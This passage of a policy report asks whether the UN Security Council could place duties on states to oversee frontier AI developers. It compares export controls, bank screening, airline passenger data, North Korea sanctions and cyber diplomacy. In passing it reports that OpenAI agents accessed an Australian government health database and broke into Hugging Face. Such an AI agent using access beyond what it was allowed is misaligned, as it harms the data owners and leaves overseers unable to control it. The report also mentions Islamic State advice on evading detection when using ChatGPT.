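Consensus also has a serious drawback, because any participant can block a decision. Repkin praised the experts in Geneva for agreeing in early September on a report with a working definition of autonomous weapons. Two months later, about 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations there on a binding treaty, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

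### Countries that fear exclusion

Developing countries also worry that others will decide how AI develops and leave them to live with the results. At the Council's September 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for new technologies.

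The Council is an awkward place to answer this fear because its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out, and a state without a seat can speak at an open debate but cannot vote. China makes the same complaint about small groups of countries in general. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Fu told the Council in December 2024 that a few countries should not determine how the world governs AI.

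Not every developing country opposes binding rules, though. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power that "a few countries and private companies" have over everyone else, and Panama's urgently wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. If the Council made American and Chinese developers test their models, Sierra Leone would get some of the protection it asked for, even though it had little part in writing the rule. It would get less from a resolution that also limited access to advanced chips, which could widen the gap in computing power that Algeria complained about.

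### France's case for the Council

France held a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026, during its month as Council president. NYU CIC describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

France's argument that AI spreads dual-use expertise builds on what the Council already does. Since before resolution 1540, the Council has treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace, partly because more people might learn to make them. If a chatbot can replace some of the training a weapon-maker needs, the Council has much the same reason to act on the chatbot as on the sale of laboratory equipment.

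The case is harder to make for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. But recent accidents have crossed borders. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government database of health statistics. That is an international matter, though far from a threat to the peace. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, argued that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks.

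The Council has also stretched the idea of a threat well beyond weapons. In resolution 2177 of September 2014, it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, so it's hard to argue that AI accidents are inherently outside its remit. But the resolution mostly called on states to act and did not invoke Chapter VII, so it is a much better precedent for discussing AI than for regulating companies.

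In November, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Council that no state or company could deal with these risks alone (Kilani, 2026, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle*). This is a good argument for cooperation, but states could cooperate outside the Council. Barrot asked states to draw up rules within the UN, which could mean the General Assembly. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that governments could not leave safety to the companies, but planned to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

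In September 2025, Poland's president asked the Security Council to develop rules for AI in armed conflict, and the Greek prime minister urged it to govern AI as it had once governed nuclear weapons. Poland's proposal concerns armies, so it would not apply to a company that trains a civilian model.

On 31 December 2025, as its two-year term ended, Slovenia took a more cautious position in a joint statement with fellow Council members France, Denmark and Greece. The four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for it, or in plain terms to keep the subject under review. They also insisted that states use AI in line with international law, and urged governments and others to work together to anticipate and address new risks.

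The four Council members that signed the statement took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Taking no position let the signatories keep the subject under discussion without settling that dispute. The statement represents only four of the Council's fifteen members and is not binding, even on them.

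Since then, the Council has mostly added forums for discussion. Its members held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, according to NYU CIC, and a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November.

### What the General Assembly's bodies can do

The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, is the obvious alternative for governments that want UN rules but distrust the Council. In August 2025, it adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

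The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review published research and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They can also issue shorter briefs, such as one in September 2026 on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The panel has no power to demand a developer's logs or enter its offices.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups compare their approaches. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs write a summary of the meeting, but participants don't negotiate an agreement. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI, so neither can take up the battlefield uses that dominate many of the Council's debates.

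Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can bind a state or a company, because the Assembly cannot give them a power it does not have. According to Xinhua, Secretary-General António Guterres described a more modest role for them in November 2026, in which the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all countries the same evidence.

At the Council's first meeting on AI, Guterres asked it to show leadership but also welcomed calls for a new UN body to administer agreed systems of monitoring (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023, official record). One model for that body was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists advise governments. The panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992. They agreed on binding emission cuts only in 1997, and those cuts took effect in 2005.

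A slow process in the Assembly could still help a later Council resolution. If most governments first agreed there on what counts as a safety test or a serious incident, India's and Indonesia's old objections would be much weaker, though the American objection would remain.

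## Have duties placed on states changed what private firms do?

Supporters and critics of copying resolution 1540 for AI disagree first about whether companies behave differently after the Council gives orders to their governments. The Council has given such orders for more than 25 years, and the resulting laws have applied to exporters, banks, airlines, shipowners and insurers. Most of the available figures are counts of reports and statutes, which are easy to tally. Evidence about what firms did is scarcer, and much more encouraging for some industries than for others.

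### Exporters under resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 obliges states to control sensitive goods, so it affects firms of every size, from chemical multinationals to machine shops. Almost every government, 185 in all, has sent the Council a first report on what it is doing to control these goods. None of the other eight reported in 2022, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023), and the total was still 185 in March 2026.

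Fewer governments have done more than report. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as their contact point for the resolution, according to Security Council Report, up from 142 three years earlier. Only 48 had submitted a voluntary plan for carrying it out by 2025, according to a UN summary of that year's Council briefing. States had held just seven peer reviews by early 2023. Naming a contact point may not achieve much. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached the contact points of 105 states. Only 34 replied, and many had trouble with reporting and were unsure of their role.

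The Committee's experts fill in each state's matrix mainly from that state's own reports and published laws. A government that has passed an export control act gets credit for its licensing rules and penalties even if its inspectors never visit a factory, because the matrix is a record of laws, not enforcement. The Committee warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

The share of completed boxes would be a poor score because every box would count equally. A missing rule on brokers would lower the score of a country with no chemical industry as much as that of a country with hundreds of plants. After the Committee finished its comprehensive review in 2022, its chair told the Council of "steady progress" and called full implementation "a long-term task", but gave no percentage. In November 2025 the chair still relied on that review when reporting "significant progress",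 according to the United Nations.

Closer checking has met resistance. During the review, Russia warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2022). The Committee's experts cannot investigate companies, so nobody at the UN can establish whether a country's exporters obey the law.

Resolution 1540 has no penalties, so it relies on incentives, according to the Stimson Center's 2024 study. Governments tend to start with whatever they already care about or can most easily get help with. The study also found that writing reports has the useful side effect of making officials from trade, finance, health and foreign ministries talk to each other. That may well improve enforcement, though it is hard to say by how much.

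In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Security Council ordered every state to control exports. By March 2026, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, had passed export control laws, according to UNODA. Companies in the other five may still have no dedicated export law to obey. Singapore, one of the six, passed its law in 2002, two years before the resolution.

At the Japanese-Philippine forum that month, officials who run these systems said licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to show whether a system worked. They also wanted to know how early it spotted risks and how firmly companies had built compliance into their own procedures.

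Even when a company screens its customers, as DHL does, it is hard to attribute the screening to resolution 1540. DHL would probably check names against sanctions lists even if the Council had never adopted the resolution, because breaching American sanctions can be very expensive.

### What made Malaysia pass its law?

Malaysia shows how hard it is to separate the Council's influence from other influences. After the SCOPE affair, police held the broker BSA Tahir for about four years under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. The authorities never charged SCOPE. Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, six years after resolution 1540.

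The act is much tougher than anything Malaysia had before. Companies need a permit to export, trans-ship or broker listed goods, and the rules also cover technology they send electronically. Fines for companies run to millions of ringgit. As passed, the act allowed the death penalty for some illegal exports that led to a death.

The trade ministry presents the act as Malaysia's way of meeting its duties under resolution 1540. The contents fit that explanation, since the act covers brokering, transit and trans-shipment, which all appear in paragraph 3 of the resolution. But the timing suggests American pressure. The lower house passed the bill about a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended President Barack Obama's first Nuclear Security Summit. American officials had complained for years about goods reaching Iran through Malaysia. In 2007 the US Commerce Department had also proposed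 stricter licensing for countries it considered likely points of diversion, a worrying prospect for an economy that depended on electronics.

The scandal and American pressure might have produced some kind of law without the Council. The resolution probably influenced what the law covered, and it let the government present the law as a UN duty instead of a favour to the United States. This contribution was real but modest, and AI can change a lot in six years.

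Malaysia has since applied the act to AI hardware. In July 2025, the trade ministry used the act's catch-all provision, which covers unlisted goods, to require 30 days' notice before anyone exported advanced American AI chips from Malaysia or trans-shipped them through it. US officials were worried at the time that such chips were reaching China. A government that already has an export control law can therefore apply it to a new technology within weeks if it has a reason to.

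### Banks, blacklists and peer review

The Council has probably changed what banks do more than what exporters do, though with a great deal of help from others. Resolution 1267 of 1999 required states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and the Council later extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. Resolution 1373 of 2001, on terrorist financing, also required every state to freeze terrorists' funds "without delay". To comply with the national laws that followed, banks have to check their customers and payments against lists of names, block any match and tell the authorities.

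The earliest measure was the amount of money frozen. A UN monitoring group reported in 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million but had found only around $10 million of it in the previous eight months. A small total is hard to interpret because it could mean that banks were missing suspicious accounts, or that terrorists had already moved their money into cash, gold and informal transfer networks.

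Much better evidence comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a small group of states founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It took on terrorist financing in 2001, and about 200 countries and territories now accept its standards, most of them through regional bodies. Assessors from other countries read a state's laws, then visit and question officials and banks. Since 2013 they have given separate grades for the laws and for how well those laws work in practice. FATF publishes both grades, and the 1540 Committee has no comparable process.

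FATF's 2022 report on the state of effectiveness and compliance found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed had only low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Those ratings cover many businesses besides banks, and firms in a country rated "moderate" may still do plenty of screening. Even so, if the gap between law and practice is this wide in an industry with peer reviewers, supervisors and large fines, it could easily be wider for the measures recorded in the 1540 matrices.

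FATF also puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Listing has no legal force, but foreign banks then ask more questions about payments to and from the country, and some stop doing business there. A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing, and argued that pressure from banks and investors was an important reason.

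Pakistan is the clearest example. The Council put Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, on its Al-Qaida sanctions list in December 2008, which obliged Pakistan to freeze his funds. FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting on the country's progress, a Pakistani court convicted Saeed of financing terrorism. Pakistan had other reasons to act, including pressure from India and the United States, but in more than eleven years the UN listing had not been enough to bring about such a conviction.

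Banks also fear national regulators, above all those in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling transactions that violated American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The case gave banks everywhere a good reason to pay for screening, although it did not rest on a UN resolution. Fear of regulators had already led some banks to overreact. In 2013 Barclays tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families.

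Resolution 1540 also bans financing the spread of weapons. In 2008 the Council pointed states to FATF's work on the subject, but FATF adopted specific guidance only in 2012, according to the Stimson Center. Ten years later, Britain was still asking for an agreed definition of "proliferation financing". Financial firms had a much clearer idea of what to do about terrorist funds, on which FATF had acted within weeks of resolution 1373.

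### Airlines and passenger data

The airline case, which has the best numbers, concerns two kinds of passenger data. Advance passenger information (API) consists mostly of passport and flight details. A passenger name record (PNR) comes from the booking and can include contact, payment and baggage details. Border officials compare the passport details with watchlists and search the booking data for suspicious patterns.

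In 2014, the UN Security Council's resolution 2178 only called upon states to require advance passenger information (API) from airlines. The Council made this an obligation in *Resolution 2396* (2017), when foreign fighters were leaving Syria and Iraq. It decided that states "shall require airlines operating in their territories" to provide API, and that states shall develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name record (PNR) data.

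The counts below come from different organisations and may not use the same definitions. The United States' *Recognition of the Tenth Anniversary of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2178* (2024) contains the early figures and those for October 2024. International Airport Review's *Aviation integral to limiting the movement of foreign terrorist fighters* (2019) contains those for 2019. The latest figures come from CTED, the Council's counter-terrorism directorate.

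| Date | States with API systems | States with PNR systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 51 | no figure |
| 2017 | no figure | about 12 |
| May 2019 | 68 | 26 |
| October 2024 | 97 | 64 |
| 2025 | over 100 | 67 |

This is fast progress by UN standards, and it is a more useful measure than reports because an airline has to send the data wherever a state has brought the requirement into force. But large gaps remain. Statewatch's *Expanding travel surveillance* cites a 2024 count by CTED in which 91 states had not implemented PNR and 46 had not implemented API. Only 63 states, about a third of UN members, had both in force, although the Council had made both compulsory in 2017.

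New systems can take years to build even in willing countries. Mongolia passed a passenger data law in January 2023 and opened an office to handle the data that December. Its software was not fully working until January 2025, seven years after the resolution, according to HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling, Drug Trafficking*. Mongolia had UN training and was one of seven countries using UN-provided software.

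The resolution does not account for all of the growth. The European Union had adopted its own PNR law in 2016 and given member states until May 2018 to implement it. That law probably explains much of the jump between 2017 and 2019, and European countries still make up a large part of the total. The United States had also been urging other governments to collect passenger data since the September 11 attacks.

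The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, also turned the duties into technical standards. Its API standard took effect shortly after resolution 2396, and a PNR standard followed in February 2021. ICAO audits states and can warn airlines about those that fall short. Statewatch considers this a powerful incentive, because an airline may stop flying to an airport that fails. Like the grey list, the audits give governments a commercial reason to do what the Council has already ordered.

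Airlines seem to have been a minor obstacle. They already hold the data for their own purposes, and border agencies can easily spot a carrier that has sent nothing because they know which flights are due. The airlines' trade association, IATA, even asked ICAO for new rules on API in 2016. In August 2026, IATA and two African airline associations urged African governments to set up systems in line with the international standards (Bielby, 2026).

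Airlines dislike having to satisfy a different rule in every country. In *Implementation of API, iAPI and PNR programs*, IATA asks each government to accept passenger data through a single channel, request only the standard items, and publish the final specifications at least six months before the rule takes effect. An AI developer facing dozens of national testing regimes might make similar requests.

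It is less clear how much the data has improved safety. A UN paper credits information-sharing, including passenger data, with helping authorities intercept fighters returning from Syria and Iraq. But it also describes terrorist groups adapting by using forged documents and other means of transport. CTED says fighters have travelled undetected on cruise ships and ferries, and that no country screens sea passengers as thoroughly as air passengers. Equivalent rules for ships are unlikely to take effect before 2029.

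Governments have also extended passenger data systems beyond their original purpose. Officials in Fiji, for example, said they would use the data to find undocumented workers. Statewatch adds that some governments introduced systems by decree while their parliaments were still debating the law. A Council order can therefore change what companies do and still give governments a power they misuse.

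### Shippers, insurers and employers of North Korean workers

The sanctions on North Korea are a harder test because firms must give up profitable business and deal with a government that constantly tries to deceive them. In resolutions adopted in 2016 and 2017, after a series of nuclear and missile tests, the Council required states to stop buying North Korean coal, iron and textiles. States also had to ban ship-to-ship transfers of goods with North Korean vessels, prohibit insurance for North Korean-controlled ships, and send home almost all North Korean workers by December 2019.

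North Korea's lawful trade collapsed under the UN bans. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, estimated that the North's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018, to about $240 million. Most of the decline happened because China, which had been by far the largest buyer, decided to enforce the bans. Many ordinary companies evidently stopped trading once their own governments told them to.

Smuggling then replaced some of the lost trade. The UN's panel of experts on North Korea, which the Council created in 2009, described tanker crews who switched off tracking transponders, painted false names on their ships and transferred oil at sea. In 2020 the panel reported an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019. The coal was worth about $370 million, more than all of the country's recorded exports in 2018.

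Insurers were better placed than traders to curb smuggling. A dozen mutual associations, most of them based in Europe, insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going ships, and a ship without their cover will struggle to enter many ports. The associations can withdraw cover from a ship involved in smuggling. This works well on owners who want to keep trading legally, but it has little effect on an old tanker with forged papers that would not use major ports such as Rotterdam anyway.

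The ban on employing North Koreans abroad is probably the clearest failure. In its last report, in March 2024, the panel cited estimates that more than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in about 40 countries. It put the income from IT workers alone at $250 million to $600 million a year. Many of these IT workers work remotely under stolen or invented identities, often from China or Russia, and the companies that pay them usually don't know they are North Korean.

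KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms in cybersecurity, hired a North Korean in 2024 after a background check and four video interviews. In a larger case, Christina Chapman of Arizona kept dozens of company laptops in her house so that workers abroad would appear to be in the United States. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The employers were mostly victims, and a stricter law against hiring North Koreans would not have helped them recognise that an applicant was North Korean.

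The Council also lost its main source of information. Russia had begun buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and on 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The mandate ended on 30 April, though the sanctions still bind every state. That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced their own monitoring team. The team has published detailed reports, but it has no UN mandate, and governments that reject it can dismiss its findings as partisan.

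### Which cases resemble frontier AI

| | Exporters (1540) | Banks | Airlines | North Korea sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of firms** | Many thousands, including small workshops | Tens of thousands | Hundreds | Any trader, shipowner or employer, but about a dozen main ship insurers |
| **How visible the conduct is** | Low, because many parts have ordinary uses | Medium, because payments leave records but owners can hide | High, because border agencies know which flights are due | Low at sea and in remote work |
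| **Who checks** | National agencies only | National supervisors and FATF assessors | Border agencies and ICAO auditors | National agencies, with UN experts until 2024 |
| **What non-compliance costs** | Whatever national law provides | Large fines, and costlier finance for a grey-listed country | National penalties, and possible loss of flights for a country that fails audits | Seized ships, lost insurance or a place on a sanctions list |
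| **Whether host states wanted the rule** | The United States and China did, while others disliked the method | Yes, especially after 2001 | Yes, with 66 co-sponsors | Yes in 2017, but Russia has since changed sides |

The most promising feature of frontier AI seems to be that it involves fewer firms than any of the four cases. Like the dozen ship insurers, the few suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing could be useful too, since they can refuse service to a developer that breaks the rules. The North Korean case suggests that refusing service would work less well on anyone prepared to use smuggled chips.

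How easy a breach is to detect depends on which conduct the Council wants to control. A very large training run is fairly easy to spot, as a scheduled flight is. Copying weights or ignoring a test result is harder to detect, much like exporting pumps mislabelled as spare parts.

The airline numbers could also be misleading, because sending passenger data costs an airline little and doesn't stop it selling tickets. A duty to notify the government of a large training run, or to report a serious incident, would be fairly similar. A duty to delay a model that has failed a safety test would be more like telling a trader to give up North Korean coal. Companies have far more reason to resist or evade that kind of rule, so success with passenger data is weak evidence that they would comply with it.

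AI has no equivalent of the FATF reviews or ICAO audits that check whether states comply, and copying resolution 1540 would not create one. Governments could design something better, but FATF took more than two decades to develop its current system, which grades results as well as laws. The chip restrictions that Belfield proposed might penalize most countries for a poor grade, but they would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

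The comparison with frontier AI is least encouraging on what the host states want. China still supports resolution 1540, and its foreign ministry says it has hosted four training courses for contact points in the region. The United States drafted that resolution and led the campaign against terrorist financing. When the Council adopted the passenger-data rule, the American delegate applauded it for giving countries "new tools and new obligations", according to the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017). In all three cases, the United States, the most powerful host state, wanted other governments to adopt rules that it already had or was eager to introduce. It has so far told the Council that it does not want any international rules on frontier AI.

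## What the Council has done about cyberattacks on privately owned systems

Companies own most of the systems that hackers attack and do much of the work of tracing intruders and repairing damage. The Security Council therefore already has experience of threats where both the target and the expertise are private, though so far it has mostly held meetings about them. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) counts 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them in the informal Arria format. Over the same years the Council adopted one resolution that mentions cybersecurity and no text devoted to the subject.

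### A resolution on power grids and airports

That resolution, number 2341, came from Ukraine. It deals with terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, transport, banking and water. The Council adopted it unanimously on 13 February 2017, during Ukraine's month as president. Ukraine's foreign minister, Pavlo Klimkin, told the Council that since 2015 malicious software had hit regional power grids and financial institutions, and that hackers had attacked Kyiv airport.

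The full text, which the UN (2017) published with its account of the debate, mentions private owners several times. In the preamble, the Council recognises that protecting infrastructure requires cooperation with "private sector owners and operators". In paragraph 5, it calls on states to form partnerships "with stakeholders, both public and private, as appropriate", to share information, train together and warn each other of attacks. It does not ask states to require the owners to secure anything. The word "cybersecurity" appears once, in a list in the preamble, between identity verification and physical protection.

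Resolution 2341 has little legal force. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and in most paragraphs it "encourages", "urges" or "calls upon". Paragraph 2 calls upon states only "to consider" developing strategies to reduce risk. Paragraph 3 is the firmest. In it, the Council recalls its 2001 decision that every state must make terrorist acts serious crimes, and calls on states to ensure that their laws cover attacks on infrastructure. The 2001 duty is binding, but it concerns the attackers. A government that lets an electricity company leave its control systems open to hackers does not breach the resolution, because each state decides what its critical infrastructure is and how to protect it.

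The Council also told its Counter-Terrorism Committee to look for good practices and gaps. The committee's staff, Interpol and the UN's counter-terrorism office published a compendium of good practices in 2018 and updated it in 2022. By November 2025 many states had laws or strategies on digital threats to infrastructure, while others lacked the capacity or found it hard to legislate, according to Security Council Report. The resolution probably contributed only a little to this progress. The European Union, for instance, had adopted its first cybersecurity directive seven months before the vote.

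A bigger limitation is that resolution 2341 deals only with terrorists, not states. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

### The 2021 debate and the voluntary norms

Governments often write to the Council about cyberattacks, but they seldom ask it to do anything. When Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack in 2022, it informed the Council but did not ask for a meeting or a finding of a threat to the peace. Georgia went a little further after an attack in October 2019 hit courts, media outlets and private companies as well as government bodies. It approached Council members informally, and they discussed the attack behind closed doors in March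 2020. Afterwards Estonia, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied the accusation, and the Council took no further action.

Estonia then organised the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity, in June 2021. Most speakers repeated positions they had already taken in the General Assembly. Estonia consulted members about a presidential statement, but gave up the idea after they disagreed over how international law applies to cyberspace and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's work.

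The Assembly's work that these members wanted to protect includes eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts set them out in 2015, and the Assembly endorsed them. Several matter to private companies:

- **Territory.** A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. It should also respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity coming from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure.
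- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not intentionally damage another country's infrastructure in breach of international law, and should protect its own. Where companies own the infrastructure, a government can do this only by helping, persuading or compelling them.
- **Vulnerabilities.** A state should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and should share information about remedies. Typically, a researcher tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Spy agencies have a reason to do the opposite, since they can use a flaw only while nobody has fixed it.

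None of these norms creates a legal duty. The territory norm also covers only what a government "knowingly" allows, and no UN body is responsible for deciding what a government knew.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

Theft from cryptocurrency firms is the clearest link between hacking and the Council's own sanctions. Malta told the UN Security Council's *9779th meeting* (2024) that the Council's experts on North Korea had investigated 58 suspected attacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. South Korea cited the experts' finding that such activity brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency and funded 40 percent of its weapons programmes.

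The hackers often start by sending a firm's employee a fake job offer or an infected file. Once inside the firm's systems, they look for the private keys, which are the secret codes that control its digital coins, and use them to transfer the coins to themselves. The firm is a victim, but its weak security also weakens the sanctions. The experts recommended better security habits, more sharing of information and closer contact with the industry. The Council never turned this advice into a duty on states to regulate the firms' security.

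The Council came closest to backing the territory norm in May 2022, when it voted on a US draft resolution that would have put the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit, on the sanctions list. The draft also called on states to take "appropriate measures" to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyber operations that evade sanctions or help pay for weapons. Such measures could include sending people home or closing businesses. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it. According to Security Council Report, the passage on cyber activity had strong support during the negotiations, so China and Russia probably objected more to the added sanctions on North Korea. Adoption would have given the norm more weight in at least one case.

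The thefts continued. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, half the total the experts had counted over seven years. The FBI blamed North Korea. By then the Council no longer had an expert panel to investigate, because Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal.

The Council has gone further against terrorist groups. Since at least 2015 it has held that the asset freeze on Islamic State and Al-Qaida covers economic resources of every kind, including those used for "Internet hosting and related services". States must therefore stop a hosting company from serving a listed group. By the same reasoning, the freeze may already prohibit selling such a group access to an AI model, though the Council has not said so. Enforcing this would be difficult. UN monitors found that Islamic State had circulated advice on how to avoid detection when using ChatGPT and had tried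 to get past identity checks with AI-generated documents.

### A hospital company at the Council table

South Korea held a second open debate on cyber threats on 20 June 2024. Almost 70 speakers took part, according to the UN. Security Council Report found them more practical than the speakers in 2021 and noted that they said more about ransomware and sanctions evasion. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. South Korea, speaking for 63 states and the European Union, wanted the Council to take a more "responsive, and evidence-based approach". Egypt warned that the Council should not set rules for everyone else. South Korea also proposed regular reports from the Secretary-General on cyber threats and was still asking the Council to consider them five months later.

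On 8 November 2024, at the request of seven members, the Council held a formal briefing on ransomware attacks against hospitals. One of the two briefers was Eduardo Conrado, president of Ascension, a non-profit company that runs 120 American hospitals. Conrado described a May 2024 attack that encrypted thousands of the company's computer systems. Nurses searched paper files for patients' medication, runners carried printed scans to surgeons, and several hospitals diverted ambulances. Ascension needed 37 days to restore its records. It spent about $130 million on its response and lost $900 million in operating revenue.

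Conrado asked for international cooperation against the criminals, but not for any particular Council decision. The other briefer, World Health Organization head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, went further and asked members to use their mandate to strengthen cybersecurity and accountability, as they had done for physical security.

The discussion then became an argument about the territory norm. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said that the criminals behind the most damaging ransomware, including the kind used against Ascension, had ties to Russia. She recalled that President Biden had asked President Putin in 2021 to rein in such groups, and she accused Russia of sheltering them. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that anonymity makes it virtually impossible to identify the source of an attack reliably. He also said that none of the accusing countries had sent Russia a request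 through the UN's directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents. Both accounts of the requests could be true, because Biden's request to Putin would not have gone through the directory. The norm includes no procedure for deciding whether Russia had received enough notice to act.

China called ransomware "essentially a cybercrime" and too technical for the Council. Russia and China pointed to the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, which 72 states signed when it opened for signature in October 2025. Both have called for binding agreements on cyberspace, so a dislike of rules does not fully explain their preference for other forums.

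Other members offered ideas the Council could use. Japan doubted that a single incident would amount to a threat to international peace, but thought a worsening trend might. The same reasoning could support an Article 39 finding about individually minor AI accidents. Slovenia suggested putting cybercriminals on sanctions lists.

The Council adopted nothing, but more than 50 states and the European Union made a joint statement to the press, recorded in the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *Joint Press Stakeout on Ransomware Attacks Against Healthcare Facilities* (2024). National police had already achieved more in February 2024, when British, American and other police seized servers belonging to LockBit, one of the gangs that Neuberger named, though the gang soon resumed its attacks.

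### The companies that sell spyware

Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell, mainly to governments, for breaking into people's phones. The most advanced kinds work even if the victim makes no mistake, and can copy messages and photos or switch on the microphone. On 14 January 2025 the United States convened an Arria-formula meeting on commercial spyware, with 15 co-sponsors. In its concept note, it described misuse as a threat to international security as well as to privacy. It cited spyware found on the phones of officials and journalists during the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, and reports that one side in Sudan's war had imported spyware, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Commercial Spyware and the Maintenance of International Peace"* (2025).

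The briefers were Julia Gavarrete, a Salvadoran journalist who had been targeted with spyware; John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto; and Shane Huntley, who ran Google's team for tracking government-backed hackers. Huntley's team was following about 40 spyware vendors. According to The Record's *UN Security Council members meet on spyware for first time* (2025), the team discovered attackers using 25 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in 2023, and spyware companies were behind 20 of them. The vendors have an interest in keeping such flaws secret, which the vulnerability norm discourages.

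The American delegate asked governments to tighten export controls and give victims a way to obtain justice. Slovenia announced that it would become the 23rd country to sign a US-led statement on spyware. Signatories promise to put safeguards on their own use of spyware and limit exports to likely abusers. China wanted to discuss cyberweapons made by states, such as the Stuxnet virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia wanted the wider UN membership to handle the subject. As is usual for an Arria-formula meeting, the Council made no decision.

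Governments and courts have put more pressure on the vendors. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department placed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on a trade blacklist, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. WhatsApp sued NSO for breaking into its users' phones, and in May 2025 a California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. A judge later cut the sum to about $4 million but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

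### The Global Mechanism

Most UN work on cyber norms now takes place in the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that the General Assembly created in 2025 to replace a series of temporary groups. All UN members can take part and decide by consensus. At its first organisational meeting, delegates broadly agreed to focus on carrying out existing norms instead of negotiating new ones, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. They also wanted companies, researchers and civil society groups to contribute while governments stayed in charge.

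The forum takes over the directory that Nebenzia mentioned, in which 121 states had named a contact by January 2026. If an attack that seems to come from abroad disables a hospital's computers, officials can look up whom to call. Russia recommended the directory to Lebanon at a Council meeting in September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon in what its government called a large-scale cyberattack. Russia could use the Council to promote the Assembly's tools while still opposing a larger role for the Council.

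According to the Stimson Center, Russia objected in the September 2025 debate on AI that the Council would be duplicating the new forum's work. The objection is reasonable for AI-assisted hacking. It makes less sense for safety tests or the theft of model weights, because the forum deals with how states behave in cyberspace and has no mandate to supervise AI developers.

In January 2026 the Council held an emergency meeting on the US military operation in Venezuela, which cyber operations reportedly supported. That March, Security Council Report recommended more formal meetings on specific cyber incidents, where members could draw attention to the voluntary norms and the directory.

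### When the company is the source of the risk

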